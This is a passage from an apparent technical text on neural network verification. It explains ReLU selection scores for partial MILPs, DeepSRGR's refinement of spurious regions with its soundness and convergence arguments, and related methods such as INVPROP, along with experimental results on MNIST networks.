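Opening y1 lowers the bound to −0.5, which proves the property with one binary variable. The width-and-weight formula ranks y3 first, but opening y3 gains nothing because y3's weight has the wrong sign. The global score rules out y3 but rates y1 and y4 equally. Only the solution-aware score accounts for the LP's solution being at the end of y4's interval, where the triangle makes no error.

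For a ReLU a two layers before z, the score follows the correction through the layer in between:

1. Correcting a changes its output by Δy_a = max(0, x_a*) − y_a*, which is never positive.
2. The input of each ReLU b in the next layer changes by Δx_b = w_ab·Δy_a.
3. The output of b then changes by
   - r(b)·Δx_b if w_bz > 0, because the LP keeps b on its upper line,
   - max(Δx_b, −x_b*) if w_bz < 0 and x_b* ≥ 0,
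   - max(0, Δx_b + x_b*) if w_bz < 0 and x_b* < 0.
4. The score of a is −Σ_b w_bz·Δy_b.

For example, let a have the interval [−1, 1], with x_a* = 0 and y_a* = 0.5. Its weight into b is −2, the weight of b into z is −1, and b has the interval [−4, 4]. Correcting a raises the input of b by 1. How much that matters depends on where b was, which other neurons also influence:

| x_b* | Change in the output of b | Solution-aware score of a | Global score of a |
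|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The global score has to use the average slope r(b) = 0.5 in every case, so it can be too high or too low.

Liao and colleagues prove that the solution-aware score never underestimates the benefit of opening a single ReLU:

0 ≤ improvement(a) ≤ score(a),

where the improvement is the fall in the upper bound on z when a is the only open ReLU. The first inequality holds because opening a ReLU only removes solutions. For the second, take the LP's solution and apply the corrections in the steps above. The corrected point gives a its true output and satisfies the constraints of the program in which a is open. Its value of z is the LP's maximum minus score(a), so the maximum with a open is at least that high, and the bound cannot fall by more than score(a). It follows that opening a ReLU with a score of 0 is useless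 on its own.

A ReLU's score estimates the gain from opening it on its own, so a ReLU that helps only in combination with others can score 0. In the sum ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the LP reaches 3 at x1 = 1 for every value of x2. If the solver returns x2 = 1, the first ReLU scores 0 and the second scores 1. Opening either one alone gains nothing, so the score of 1 is an overestimate, but the first ReLU is needed once the second is open. If the solver returns x2 = 0, both score 0.5.

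The proof also assumes that the corrected inputs x_b stay inside their intervals. This holds when the intervals come from the same LP relaxation, but it can fail when a more exact program computed them and the partial MILP includes them as constraints. Suppose two ReLUs a and c have the same input, and b receives y_a − y_c + 1. An exact program finds that b's input is always 1. If the partial MILP includes this as a constraint, giving a its true output forces c to its true output too. The score of a does not count the resulting fall in z. In such cases the score is still a reasonable guide, but it is no longer a guaranteed upper limit.

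### How many binary variables the better score saves

Liao and colleagues compared the scores on CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs. For one image, they computed the average interval width in the fourth layer with 0 to 30 open ReLUs per program. Four ReLUs chosen by the solution-aware score gave the same average width as 24 chosen by the formula from *Divide and Slide*, so they report needing about six times fewer binary variables. Ten ReLUs chosen by the solution-aware score matched 22 chosen by the global score. Random choice was the worst of the four methods.

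They report similar patterns for other images, and on a second image the global score needed about three times as many ReLUs as the solution-aware score. But the factor of six comes from one layer of one network. Part of it also arises because they applied the older formula only to the previous layer, so it could not open important ReLUs further back.

The solution-aware score reduces runtime by less than it reduces the number of variables. The global score picks many ReLUs that do not affect the bound, but these add little to the runtime because the solver handles them quickly. The solution-aware score was still faster at every level of precision. Its runtime also varied about half as much between output neurons, which makes it easier to decide in advance how many ReLUs to open.

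The solution-aware score worked well for choosing which ReLUs to refine but poorly for ordering the splits. With 60 ReLUs chosen by that score, Gurobi took 306 seconds when it chose the split order itself, 281 seconds when it followed the global scores, and 971 seconds when it followed the solution-aware scores. The solution-aware score is specific to one LP solution, and after a few splits the solver is working on cases with quite different solutions.

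The number of ReLUs to open is still set by hand. On the fully connected MNIST networks, Liao and colleagues open 48 per program for neurons in layer 2, at least 21 in layer 3, 11 in layer 4, and so on down to 1 in layer 8, with 14 for the outputs. They chose these numbers so that each hidden layer takes about the same time. From layer 3 on, a program may open up to three more ReLUs, but only those that score above 0.01, since each of the others can hardly improve the bound on its own.

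For the outputs of CNN-B-Adv, the method starts with 45 open ReLUs and goes up to 300 if necessary. If the solver finds a feasible point of the partial MILP with a negative score difference, more solving time cannot prove the property with the current set of open ReLUs. The method then opens more ReLUs until the smallest score difference found is around 0.1, and lets the solver try to raise its proven bound above 0.

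## Spurious regions and how DeepSRGR rules them out

The refinements so far tighten bounds that hold for every allowed input. Yang and colleagues' tool, DeepSRGR, instead bounds the neurons only for inputs that would violate the property. It keeps tightening these bounds until it either proves that no such input exists or stops without a proof.

### The potential spurious region

Suppose DeepPoly cannot prove that the right label c beats label t. DeepSRGR takes all the bounds that DeepPoly computed and adds one more constraint:

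score of c − score of t ≤ 0.

The points that satisfy all these constraints form the potential spurious region for t. Each point assigns a value to every input and neuron. The hidden values may differ from those the network computes, because the constraints on unstable ReLUs are relaxed. In Example A, the region contains the point x1 = x2 = −1 with y1 = 1 and y2 = 0.5, although the network computes y1 = 0 for that input.

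If the region contains a point that the network actually produces, that point's input is a counterexample. Otherwise the region is spurious and c scores higher than t on the whole box, so proving the region spurious proves the property for t.

DeepSRGR needs a separate region for each label other than c, because robustness fails if any of them scores at least as high as c, and a single LP cannot express an "or" of constraints. A network with ten labels can therefore have up to nine regions, though DeepPoly often rules out some labels by itself.

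### Bounds that hold only for violations

A conditional bound holds for every input that would violate the property and may be false for other inputs. In Example A, x3 ranges over [−2, 2] on the whole box, but any input with y2 − y1 ≤ 0 must have x3 in [−1/3, 1], as shown below. More generally, Shmuel and Katz call a set of constraints a lemma derived from a verification problem if every violating input satisfies it. If no input satisfies the lemma, the property holds.

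If a conditional analysis, which considers only inputs that violate the property, finds l > u for some neuron, it has proved the property, because no such inputs exist. In an ordinary analysis, l > u means there is a bug, because every input gives the neuron some value. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) describes the conditional case as a minimisation of the score difference over violating inputs alone. If there are none, the minimum over the empty set is plus infinity.

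Conditional bounds are narrower because they cover only some of the inputs, so a verifier cannot reuse them as bounds for all inputs. Suppose Example A had a third label with the score 1.4·y1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the network gives this label 2.8 and the right label 2.5, so the network is not robust. But if a verifier kept the intervals from the analysis of the label with score y1, including x3 ≤ 1, it would compute a lower bound of 0.1 for the difference and certify a false property. The input that breaks the property has x3 = 2. The old intervals exclude it because they were computed only for inputs where the label with score y1 beats the right label, which does not happen at this input.

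For the same reason, DeepSRGR starts again from DeepPoly's original bounds for each label. A single interval that covers every possible counterexample must run from the smallest l to the largest u over all the remaining labels.

An ordinary bound for a neuron depends only on earlier layers, so one pass from input to output is enough. A conditional bound can also depend on every layer between the neuron and the output, because the constraint on the scores applies at the end of the network. Tighter bounds in layer 5 can tighten those in layer 2, which can then tighten those in layer 5 again. Kotha and colleagues therefore recompute the bounds of all layers in rounds, and DeepSRGR also works in rounds.

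### The second pass on Example A

DeepPoly's first pass on Example A ended with the bound y2 − y1 ≥ −0.5. The region for the label with score y1 consists of the first pass's constraints together with y2 − y1 ≤ 0. Since y2 = x1 + x2 + 2.5 exactly, the added constraint means that

y1 ≥ x1 + x2 + 2.5.

The upper line from the first pass limits how large y1 can be:

y1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1.

Both can hold only if x1 + x2 + 2.5 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1, which simplifies to

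x1 + 3·x2 ≤ −3.

Every violating input must satisfy this inequality. Within the box, x2 is at least −1, so x1 is at most 0. Also, x1 is at least −1, so x2 is at most −2/3. The inputs that remain form a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, −2/3). The value of x3 = x1 − x2 at these corners is 0, 1 and −1/3, so x3 lies in [−1/3, 1]. DeepSRGR gets the same bounds by solving six LPs, which minimise and maximise x1, x2 and x3.

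DeepPoly then runs again with the new intervals:

| Quantity | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| x2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, −2/3] |
| x3 | [−2, 2] | [−1/3, 1] |
| x4 | [0.5, 4.5] | [0.5, 1.83] |
| Upper line of y1 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | 0.75·x3 + 0.25 |
| Lower line of y1 | 0 | x3 |
| Lower bound on y2 − y1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The last row comes from back-substitution with the new upper line:

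y2 − y1 ≥ (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − 0.75·(x1 − x2) − 0.25

= 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 2.25,

which is smallest at x1 = x2 = −1, where it equals 0.25.

So any input with y2 − y1 ≤ 0 would also have y2 − y1 ≥ 0.25. This is impossible, so no such input exists and the property holds. The neuron that outputs y1 is still unstable in the second pass.

Some of the LPs were redundant here. With x3 in [−1/3, 1], the bound would have been 0.25 even on the original input box, because the minimum is at a corner that both boxes share. If DeepSRGR had computed only the new input box, DeepPoly would have found the interval for x3 without further LPs. In larger networks, neither set of bounds can generally replace the other.

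### The algorithm

DeepSRGR works as follows:

1. It runs DeepPoly on the whole input box. It records which neurons are unstable and lists the labels t for which the lower bound on the score difference is not positive. If there are none, the property holds.
2. It takes the next label t on the list and forms the region for t. It also adds the constraint that c scores at least as high as each label it has already ruled out.
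3. It asks an LP solver whether the region contains any point. If not, it has ruled out t.
4. It solves two LPs for each input and each unstable neuron, to find the smallest and largest values they take in the region.
5. It fixes the neurons that have become stable as always active or always inactive.
6. It runs DeepPoly again on the smaller input box. The neurons from step 4 keep the intervals and behaviour that the LPs gave them, and DeepPoly computes new intervals for the others.
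7. If the new lower bound on the score difference is positive, it has ruled out t. Otherwise it goes back to step 3.

In the experiments, DeepSRGR runs steps 3 to 7 at most five times per label. It returns "yes" for the property if it rules out every label and "unknown" if even one remains. It never returns "no" because it does not look for counterexamples.

Step 4 takes most of the time. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so with 300 unstable neurons, one round for one label takes 2,168 LPs. Five rounds for nine labels would take almost 100,000. Each LP is also larger than in layer-by-layer refinement, because the added constraint is on the output and so every LP must contain the whole network. In a network with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons, an LP that bounds a neuron in layer 2 has about 4,400 variables, compared with 1,184 in layer-by-layer refinement.

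The LPs within a round can run in parallel. Yang and colleagues solved them with the open-source solver CBC, running up to 96 processes at once on a server.

Shmuel and Katz use smaller LPs in their verifier. In a forward pass, the LP for a neuron contains only constraints on its layer and earlier ones. A backward pass then carries the negated property from the output towards the input, using constraints on the neuron's layer and later ones. Each LP leaves out part of the network, so a single bound can be looser than the one DeepSRGR would find with the same constraints.

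### Why a "yes" is sound

Call the full list of values that the network computes for one input a run: the inputs, every pre-activation and post-activation, and the scores. A violating run for t starts from an input in the box and ends with t scoring at least as high as c. Yang and colleagues prove soundness with a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and that each round preserves:

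every violating run for t satisfies all the constraints that DeepSRGR currently holds.

Before the first round, the constraints come from DeepPoly's first pass. DeepPoly is sound, so every run from the input box satisfies them, including any run that violates the property.

Now assume the invariant holds at the start of a round, and take any violating run. It satisfies the current constraints by assumption and the added constraint by definition, so it is a feasible point of every LP in step 4. The run's value at each input and unstable neuron therefore lies between the minimum and maximum computed for it, so its inputs lie in the new box and its values at the unstable neurons lie in the new intervals. If an interval has l ≥ 0, the neuron is active in this run, and if it has u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive, so step 5 is correct for the run.

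In step 6, the weighted-sum constraints hold for every run. The lines around an unstable ReLU hold whenever its pre-activation lies in [l, u], as it does for this run. Back-substitution combines these linear bounds and ends with a box that contains the run's inputs, so the intervals it computes for the remaining neurons also contain the run's values. The run therefore satisfies all the new constraints, and the invariant holds for the next round.

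DeepSRGR rules out t if no point satisfies the constraints together with the added one, or if the lower bound on the score difference is positive. A violating run would contradict either condition, so none exists. The constraints on labels already ruled out do not affect the argument, because DeepSRGR has proved them for every input in the box. They are the only kind of result it can carry over from one label to the next.

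Step 6 breaks DeepPoly's rule that a neuron's concrete bounds must cover every value its linear bounds allow, because the rerun may use an LP interval tighter than the one the linear bounds imply. Suppose Example A had one more ReLU, with input z = x1 + 3·x2 + 3.5. All violating inputs satisfy x1 + 3·x2 ≤ −3, so the LPs give z the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. But the new input box also contains the point x1 = 0, x2 = −2/3, where z = 1.5. The upper line for [−0.5, 0.5] is 0.5·z + 0.25, which equals 1 at z = 1.5, while the ReLU outputs 1.5.

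DeepPoly's constraints are thus wrong for that input. This does not invalidate the proof, because the network computes y2 = 1.83 and y1 = 0.67 there, which is not a violation. Yang and colleagues redefine the constraints to represent only the points that satisfy the linear bounds and also lie within all the intervals [l, u]. The proof only has to cover violating runs, and these meet both conditions.

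The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Yang and colleagues ignored rounding errors in their implementation because sound linear programming did not scale to their experiments. The LP intervals therefore carry the same numerical risk as the solver bounds discussed earlier.

### Full triangles in the LPs

Yang and colleagues describe three ways to make the regions smaller. The simplest is to use the full triangle in the LPs. As with ordinary LPs, this makes no difference in Example A but helps when the added constraint pushes a ReLU's output down.

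In Example B, z = a − 0.5·s, where a = ReLU(s) and s = x1 + x2 ranges over [−2, 2]. To verify the property z > −0.25, DeepSRGR adds its negation, z ≤ −0.25, as a constraint. The two lower lines together imply a ≥ 0.5·s, so z ≥ 0. The region is therefore empty, and the feasibility test in step 3 detects this with one LP.

With only DeepPoly's line a ≥ 0, the region contains points with s between 0.5 and 2. DeepSRGR solves its six LPs, finds that the ReLU is always active for violating inputs, and replaces a by s. The rerun still fails. The new input box is [−0.5, 1] for both inputs, and back-substitution over it gives z = 0.5·s ≥ −0.5, because it does not use the refined bound s ≥ 0.5. The next feasibility test does use that bound, which gives z ≥ 0.25 and contradicts z ≤ −0.25. So DeepSRGR finds the proof, but only after an extra round. The example also shows why the algorithm has the feasibility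 test as well as the check after DeepPoly.

### Restricting the region to a tie

A less obvious improvement replaces "t scores at least as high as c" by "t and c score the same":

score of c − score of t = 0.

If the box contains no tie between c and t, then t never beats c in the box, because the scores of a ReLU network are continuous. The original image gets the label c, so the score of c minus the score of t is positive there. If this difference were negative at some other input in the box, it would have to be 0 somewhere on the straight line between the two inputs. That point would also be in the box, because a box contains the whole line between any two of its points.

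How much the tie constraint, which sets the difference to 0, helps depends on the depth of the neuron. Assume the property holds, and take an input for which the relaxation allows a negative difference. In the first round, the constraints also allow the network's real run on that input, which has a positive difference. Because the constraints are linear, they allow every mixture of these two points, including one with a difference of exactly 0. The tie constraint therefore leaves the same set of inputs as the original constraint, so it cannot tighten the bounds for the inputs or for layer 1 any further in the first round.

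A tie can still tighten the bounds of deeper neurons. Suppose a later layer of Example A computed y1 − y2 − 0.25 for another label. The constraint y2 − y1 ≤ 0 gives this neuron the interval [−0.25, 0.25], so it remains unstable. With the tie y1 = y2, its value is exactly −0.25, so it is inactive. From the second round on, the constraints may exclude the real run on a harmless input, and then the tie can tighten bounds in any layer.

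Yang and colleagues cannot use the tie for quantitative robustness, a weaker property that requires only a certain share of the inputs in the box to get the right label. Ties can occur on a set with no volume even when the mislabeled inputs beyond them make up a large part of the box. To prove quantitative robustness, DeepSRGR adds up the volumes of the input boxes that remain for the labels it could not rule out. In Example A, the box after the first set of LPs is 1 wide and 1/3 high, a twelfth of the original area, so even without a second pass, DeepSRGR would have proved that the network labels at least 11/12 of the inputs (about 91.7%) correctly.

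It is unclear how much the tie adds in practice. The 2020 version of the paper by Yang and colleagues uses it in the main comparison with DeepPoly. The published 2021 version lists only the other two improvements, yet reports the same number of verified images and the same runtimes.

### Which label to rule out first

Each label that DeepSRGR rules out adds a constraint to the regions of the labels that follow, so the order matters. DeepSRGR starts with the smallest regions, which should be the easiest to rule out, and leaves the largest for last, when it has the most constraints. Measuring the size of a region with thousands of dimensions is hard, so DeepSRGR estimates it from DeepPoly's lower bound on the score difference. The closer this bound is to zero, the smaller the region is likely to be.

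The rule can produce a poor order. Suppose Example A had a third label with the score y1 − 0.2. DeepPoly's lower bounds would be −0.5 for the label with score y1 and −0.3 for the new one, so DeepSRGR would start with the new label and need a round of LPs for each label. In the opposite order, it would first prove that y2 > y1, which immediately rules out the new label because its score is always lower than y1.

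Leaving the hardest label for last also wastes time when verification fails, because one surviving label makes the whole answer "unknown" after DeepSRGR has already worked through the easier ones. Starting with the hardest label would reveal such failures sooner, but DeepSRGR would have fewer constraints to help rule that label out.

### Conditional bounds without an LP solver

Kotha and colleagues compute similar bounds with a method called INVPROP, which uses bound propagation on a GPU in place of the LPs. It treats the added constraint as a penalty with a multiplier, just as bound propagation handles other extra constraints. For Example A, take any γ ≥ 0. A violating input has y2 − y1 ≤ 0, so subtracting γ·(y2 − y1) from x3 cannot make it smaller:

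x3 ≤ x3 − γ·(y2 − y1).

DeepPoly has already shown that y2 − y1 ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5. Substituting this gives

x3 ≤ (x1 − x2) − γ·(0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5).

The largest value of the right-hand side over the original box is 1 + |1 − 0.5·γ|. This equals the ordinary bound, 2, at γ = 0 and the LP bound, 1, at γ = 2. The same calculation for the lower bound gives −1/3 at γ = 2/3.

In a real network, INVPROP uses gradient steps to optimise both the multipliers and the slopes of the ReLUs' lower lines. With every γ at 0, it reduces to the slope optimisation of α-CROWN. INVPROP starts at the last hidden layer, works back to the input, and repeats this as long as the bounds improve. If it refines every layer, its computation grows with the square of the network's depth. To limit this, Kotha and colleagues suggest using the added constraint only for layers close to the output.

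Zhou and colleagues offer an even cheaper variant that tightens only the input box. In Example A, the constraint x1 + 3·x2 ≤ −3 can be solved for each input in turn, with the other input set to whichever end of its interval gives the most room:

x1 ≤ −3 − 3·(−1) = 0 and x2 ≤ (−3 − (−1))/3 = −2/3.

They prove that for a single linear constraint this formula gives the smallest box containing all the remaining inputs. The verifier then recomputes the hidden neurons' intervals from stored linear expressions. In Example A, the stored expression x1 − x2 gives the interval [−1/3, 1] for x3, and one more back-substitution for the score difference gives 0.25. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that a full new pass can take 10 seconds, while reusing the stored expressions takes 0.3 seconds.

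This variant loses information when the remaining inputs don't fill the box. In Example A they fill only half of it. The extra neuron z from the soundness example would get the interval [−0.5, 1.5] from the box but [−0.5, 0.5] from the LP. For selected neurons, Zhou and colleagues therefore apply the linear constraints directly, using the search for multipliers described earlier.

### Refining from a region or from a point

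DeepSRGR resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique in program verification that replaces the system with a simpler one and tries to verify that instead. The simpler system allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. If verification fails, the verifier returns one concrete counterexample. If this counterexample also violates the property in the original system, the property is false. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the method refines the simpler system to exclude it, then tries again.

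Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, apply this technique to neural networks by making the network smaller. They first rewrite the network so that each hidden neuron has outgoing weights of only one sign and always pushes the output in one direction. This makes the network up to four times larger. They then merge neurons of the same type within a layer, in a way that never lowers the output. If the smaller network's output never exceeds the allowed limit, neither does the original's. When the verifier returns a spurious counterexample, they split some of the merged neurons and verify again.

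Suppose we did something similar with the relaxation in Example A, where the LP returns the spurious point x1 = x2 = −1 with y1 = 1. Removing only this point would achieve little, because every input in the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, −2/3) has its own spurious point. A refinement guided by one point has to generalise to others, and how well it does depends on the point and the heuristic. DeepSRGR uses the constraints of the whole region, so its new bounds apply to all these points at once. Yang and colleagues say they also chose this approach because a concrete counterexample is hard to construct in their setting.

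Starting from a concrete point lets the method disprove properties as well as prove them, because each candidate either refutes the property or shows where the simplified network is wrong. Splitting all the merged neurons gives a network equivalent to the original, so with an exact verifier the method eventually reaches an answer. DeepSRGR has no such guarantee, even with unlimited rounds, because it never treats an unstable ReLU exactly.

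The choice of which merged neurons to split greatly affects the runtime. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) presents another method that shrinks the network and then refines it to exclude a given spurious counterexample. It was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the most closely related earlier method. It also cut the verification time of two exact verifiers, by up to 86.3% for Marabou and 78.0% for Planet. The speedups of these methods are weak evidence of how DeepSRGR performs, because they come from reducing the number of neurons that an exact verifier has to handle, whereas DeepSRGR keeps the network as it is and narrows the neurons' intervals.

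## What repeated refinement gains and where it stops

Each round of DeepSRGR narrows some intervals and runs DeepPoly again on a smaller input box. The aim is to tighten the constraints every round until no violating point remains, but a round can loosen some of them, and progress can stop before the spurious region is empty.

### A smaller input range can give a looser result

The cause is the switch between lower lines that also affects RefinePoly. For y = ReLU(x), DeepPoly uses y ≥ x on the range [−2, 3] but y ≥ 0 on [−2, 1]. Yang and colleagues point out that x = 1, y = 0 therefore satisfies the constraints for the smaller range but violates y ≥ x, which applies on the larger one. So DeepPoly's result on a smaller range need not lie inside its result on a larger one.

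Narrowing a neuron's bounds can change the lower line DeepPoly uses for it, which can make a stable neuron in the next layer unstable again. Suppose x is an input, y = ReLU(x), and the next layer computes y − x + 0.5. With x in [−2, 3], DeepPoly uses y ≥ x, which gives this neuron a lower bound of 0.5, so it is always active. If DeepSRGR then narrows x to [−2, 1], DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0, and the lower bound drops to −0.5. The LPs in the next round would repair this, but that uses up one of DeepSRGR's five rounds. The analysis remains sound because both sets of constraints hold for every violating run.

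### What the convergence theorem covers

Kleene's fixed-point theorem is a standard tool for showing that repeated analyses converge, but it requires an operation that never gives a larger result for a smaller input. A DeepSRGR round does not have this property, so Yang and colleagues prove something weaker.

Each unstable neuron has two possible lower lines, so K unstable neurons allow at most 2^K combinations. If the rounds continued forever, at least one combination would recur infinitely often. Yang and colleagues consider only the rounds that use that combination and argue that each result lies inside the previous one. They then show that this shrinking sequence has a limit that DeepPoly can represent, with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per variable. Their proof in the 2020 version of the paper adds one variable at a time. The coefficients of the bounds stay within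 a fixed range, so some subsequence of them converges, and the limiting coefficients describe the limit set.

The theorem guarantees a shrinking subsequence and finitely many limits. If only one combination recurs infinitely often, there is a single limit; otherwise the full sequence may keep moving between several. The theorem gives no estimate of the number of rounds. Most importantly for verification, it doesn't guarantee that the limit is empty when the property holds. If the limit is not empty, DeepSRGR may answer "unknown" however long it runs.

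### How much the verified radius grows

Yang and colleagues trained seven fully connected MNIST networks and picked three images. For each image and network, they searched for the largest radius at which DeepPoly could prove robustness and the largest at which DeepSRGR could. The table shows the results for the first image. A neuron is "decided" if DeepSRGR found it to be always active or always inactive for violating inputs. The last four columns describe DeepSRGR's run at its largest radius.

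| Network | Radius, DeepPoly | Radius, DeepSRGR | Unstable neurons | Decided, highest for any label | Labels to rule out | Rounds for all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×20 | 0.034 | 0.047 | 51 | 74.5% | 6 | 17 |
| 3×50 | 0.049 | 0.066 | 88 | 78.4% | 6 | 15 |
| 3×100 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 180 | 56.7% | 6 | 19 |
| 6×100 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 305 | 80.3% | 7 | 20 |
| 6×200 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 683 | 39.7% | 7 | 18 |
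| 9×200 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 987 | 30.1% | 9 | 29 |
| 6×500 | 0.037 | 0.044 | 1,504 | 64.9% | 9 | 36 |

Across all three images, the radius grew by 35% to 38% on the smallest network but only about 10% to 12% on the deepest. Each label took 2.9 rounds on average, and about half took at most two.

A high share of decided neurons, such as the 92.6% reached for one image on the 6×500 network, mostly shows that the region has nearly vanished. The property holds in all these runs, so no inputs violate it, and as the region shrinks towards nothing, more neurons end up on one side of zero within it. The share is therefore a poor guide to how the neurons behave on the whole box. A proof also doesn't need a high share. For the first image on the 9×200 network, DeepSRGR decided only 10% of the unstable neurons per label on average, and in Example A it decided none.

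### Verified images and their cost

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues fixed a challenging radius for each of four networks and ran DeepPoly and DeepSRGR on 50 random MNIST images. The last column shows DeepSRGR's total time divided by how many more images it verified than DeepPoly, assuming that the average time covers all 50 images.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | DeepSRGR | Average time | Longest time | Time per extra image |
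|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 s | 3,384 s | 31 minutes |
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s | 7,508 s | 2 hours |
| 6×200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s | 23,157 s | 8 hours |
| 9×200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s | 61,760 s | 11 hours |

DeepSRGR verified 11 to 21 more images per network than DeepPoly, out of 50. On the 9×200 network, a DeepPoly run took at most 100 seconds, while DeepSRGR took two and a half hours on average and 17 hours on the slowest image. Kotha and colleagues later cited these results for comparison and listed 31 verified images for the 6×200 network, but both versions of the paper by Yang and colleagues give 25. The 31 is probably a copying error, since it is also the result for the 6×100 network.

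The number of LPs explains most of the time. Take the first image on the 6×200 network, with 784 inputs and 683 unstable neurons. DeepSRGR minimises and maximises each of these, so one round takes up to

2 · (784 + 683) = 2,934 LPs.

It used 18 rounds to rule out seven labels, which required at most 52,812 LPs for one image. The true number is somewhat lower because decided neurons need no further LPs. The same calculation gives at most 102,718 LPs for the 9×200 network and 164,736 for the 6×500 network.

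More than half of the LPs in the 6×200 example bound input pixels. On the 6×20 network, which has only 51 unstable neurons, the share is 94%. These LPs are useful because a smaller input box tightens every bound that DeepPoly computes by back-substitution, but they mean that any MNIST network needs at least 1,568 LPs per round.

Part of DeepSRGR's runtime also comes from its implementation, which Yang and colleagues wrote in Python. Zhong and colleagues rewrote it in C for their experiments so that the choice of programming language would not distort the comparison.

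### More rounds add little

DeepSRGR failed to verify 15 of the 50 images on the 3×100 network. To find out whether it had stopped too early, Yang and colleagues reran these images with the limit raised from 5 rounds per label to 20, and then to 50. DeepSRGR verified two more images with the limit of 20 and no others with the limit of 50.

The longer runs ruled out 13 more labels. Nine of them took only six to eight rounds, and the other four took 13, 22, 27 and 32. But each of the 13 remaining images had at least one label that 50 rounds did not rule out.

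DeepSRGR decided 102.8 neurons on average for the labels it ruled out, almost half of them in the last round, but only 8.5 for the labels that survived. After round 9, none of the surviving labels' neurons changed from unstable to stable or switched lower lines, although the region was still not empty. The endless switching between combinations that the theorem leaves open did not occur here.

At least eight of these 13 images are robust, even though 50 rounds did not prove it. Kotha and colleagues later proved robustness for 45 of the same 50 images with a GPU-based verifier, so at most five of the 50 can be non-robust.

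Repeated rounds can gain much more when the initial bounds are very loose. Kotha and colleagues bounded the set of states from which a simulated vehicle would hit an obstacle ten steps later, starting with only the range of valid states as a constraint on the inputs. Repeated rounds with their method, INVPROP, narrowed the hidden neurons' intervals by about two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the computed region by about four orders of magnitude.

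### Why the rounds stall

Zhong and colleagues attribute the stall to the triangle relaxation, which causes the single-neuron barrier. But DeepSRGR's conditional intervals sometimes let it get past that barrier, so its limit is not quite the same.

The earlier pair p = ReLU(x1 + x2) and q = ReLU(x1 − x2), with inputs in [−1, 1], shows both outcomes. The true maximum of p + q is 2, and the single-neuron barrier is 3. Suppose the property is p + q < 2.5. The upper lines give p + q ≤ x1 + 2, so a violating input must have x1 ≥ 0.5. Both pre-activations then lie in [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2], and the new upper lines give

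p + q ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This contradicts p + q ≥ 2.5, so one round proves a property that the LP with ordinary bounds cannot.

Tighter limits take more rounds. The table shows the upper bound on p + q for violating inputs after each round:

| Property | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p + q < 2.5 | 2.4 | | | | | | |
| p + q < 2.1 | 2.62 | 2.32 | 2.12 | 2.01 | | | |
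| p + q < 2.01 | 2.66 | 2.39 | 2.21 | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.02 | 2.005 |

DeepSRGR runs at most five rounds, so it would return "unknown" for the last property, although two more rounds prove it. Both neurons stay unstable throughout. Zhong and colleagues' verifier has an optional shortcut that gives up on an image when a round updates no ReLU neurons. If the rule counts only neurons that become stable, it would stop after the first round here.

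The property p + q − x1 < 1.5 also holds, because p + q − x1 equals the larger of |x1| and |x2|, which is at most 1. But the upper lines allow p + q − x1 to be 2 at every input in the box. Every input therefore has a point in the region, and the LPs return the original intervals for x1, x2 and both pre-activations. The second round starts from the same bounds as the first, so more rounds will not help.

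DeepSRGR cannot always cut off the ends of a neuron's interval, even though the triangle relaxation is exact there, because another neuron's error can keep those ends in the spurious region. At x1 = x2 = 1, for instance, p must be 2, its correct value, but q has input 0 and the relaxation allows it to be 1 instead of 0, which is enough to violate the property. The error in p likewise keeps the ends of q's interval in the region. The inequality p + q ≤ x1 + 1, which links the two neurons, holds for every input and proves the property immediately.

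### Bounding the share of misclassified inputs

When refinement does not rule out every other label, the remaining boxes can still prove quantitative robustness. Yang and colleagues call a network η-robust at an input if at least a share η of the surrounding box, by volume, gets the same label as the input. The total volume of the remaining boxes, divided by that of the original box, is an upper bound on 1 − η, the share of misclassified inputs. The bound still holds if the boxes overlap, but it is looser.

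Each box can also contain inputs that the constraints rule out. In Example A, they make up half of the box. Yang and colleagues use boxes anyway because computing the exact volume of a many-sided region in high dimensions is too hard, and estimating it by random sampling could give an unsound answer.

The analysis can also split the input region into parts and handle each one separately. If DeepPoly alone proves robustness on enough of the parts, the analysis can stop there.

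DeepSRGR and DeepPoly were compared on how tightly they bound the misclassified share of an input region, using three of the five-input ACAS Xu networks. The regions were centred on five random input points, with radii 0.02 to 0.06 larger than the largest DeepPoly could verify at that point on that network. Each region was split into 32 parts, and DeepPoly's bound was the proportion of parts it could not verify. DeepSRGR's bound was at most half of DeepPoly's in more than 90% of cases, and less than a tenth of it in more than 75%.

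Part of this gap arises because each failed part adds 1/32, or 3.1%, to DeepPoly's bound, even if DeepPoly's constraints leave room for violations in only a small corner of that part. Splitting the region into more parts would have tightened DeepPoly's bound too, and each DeepPoly run is fast, but the experiment did not compare the two tools with equal computing time.

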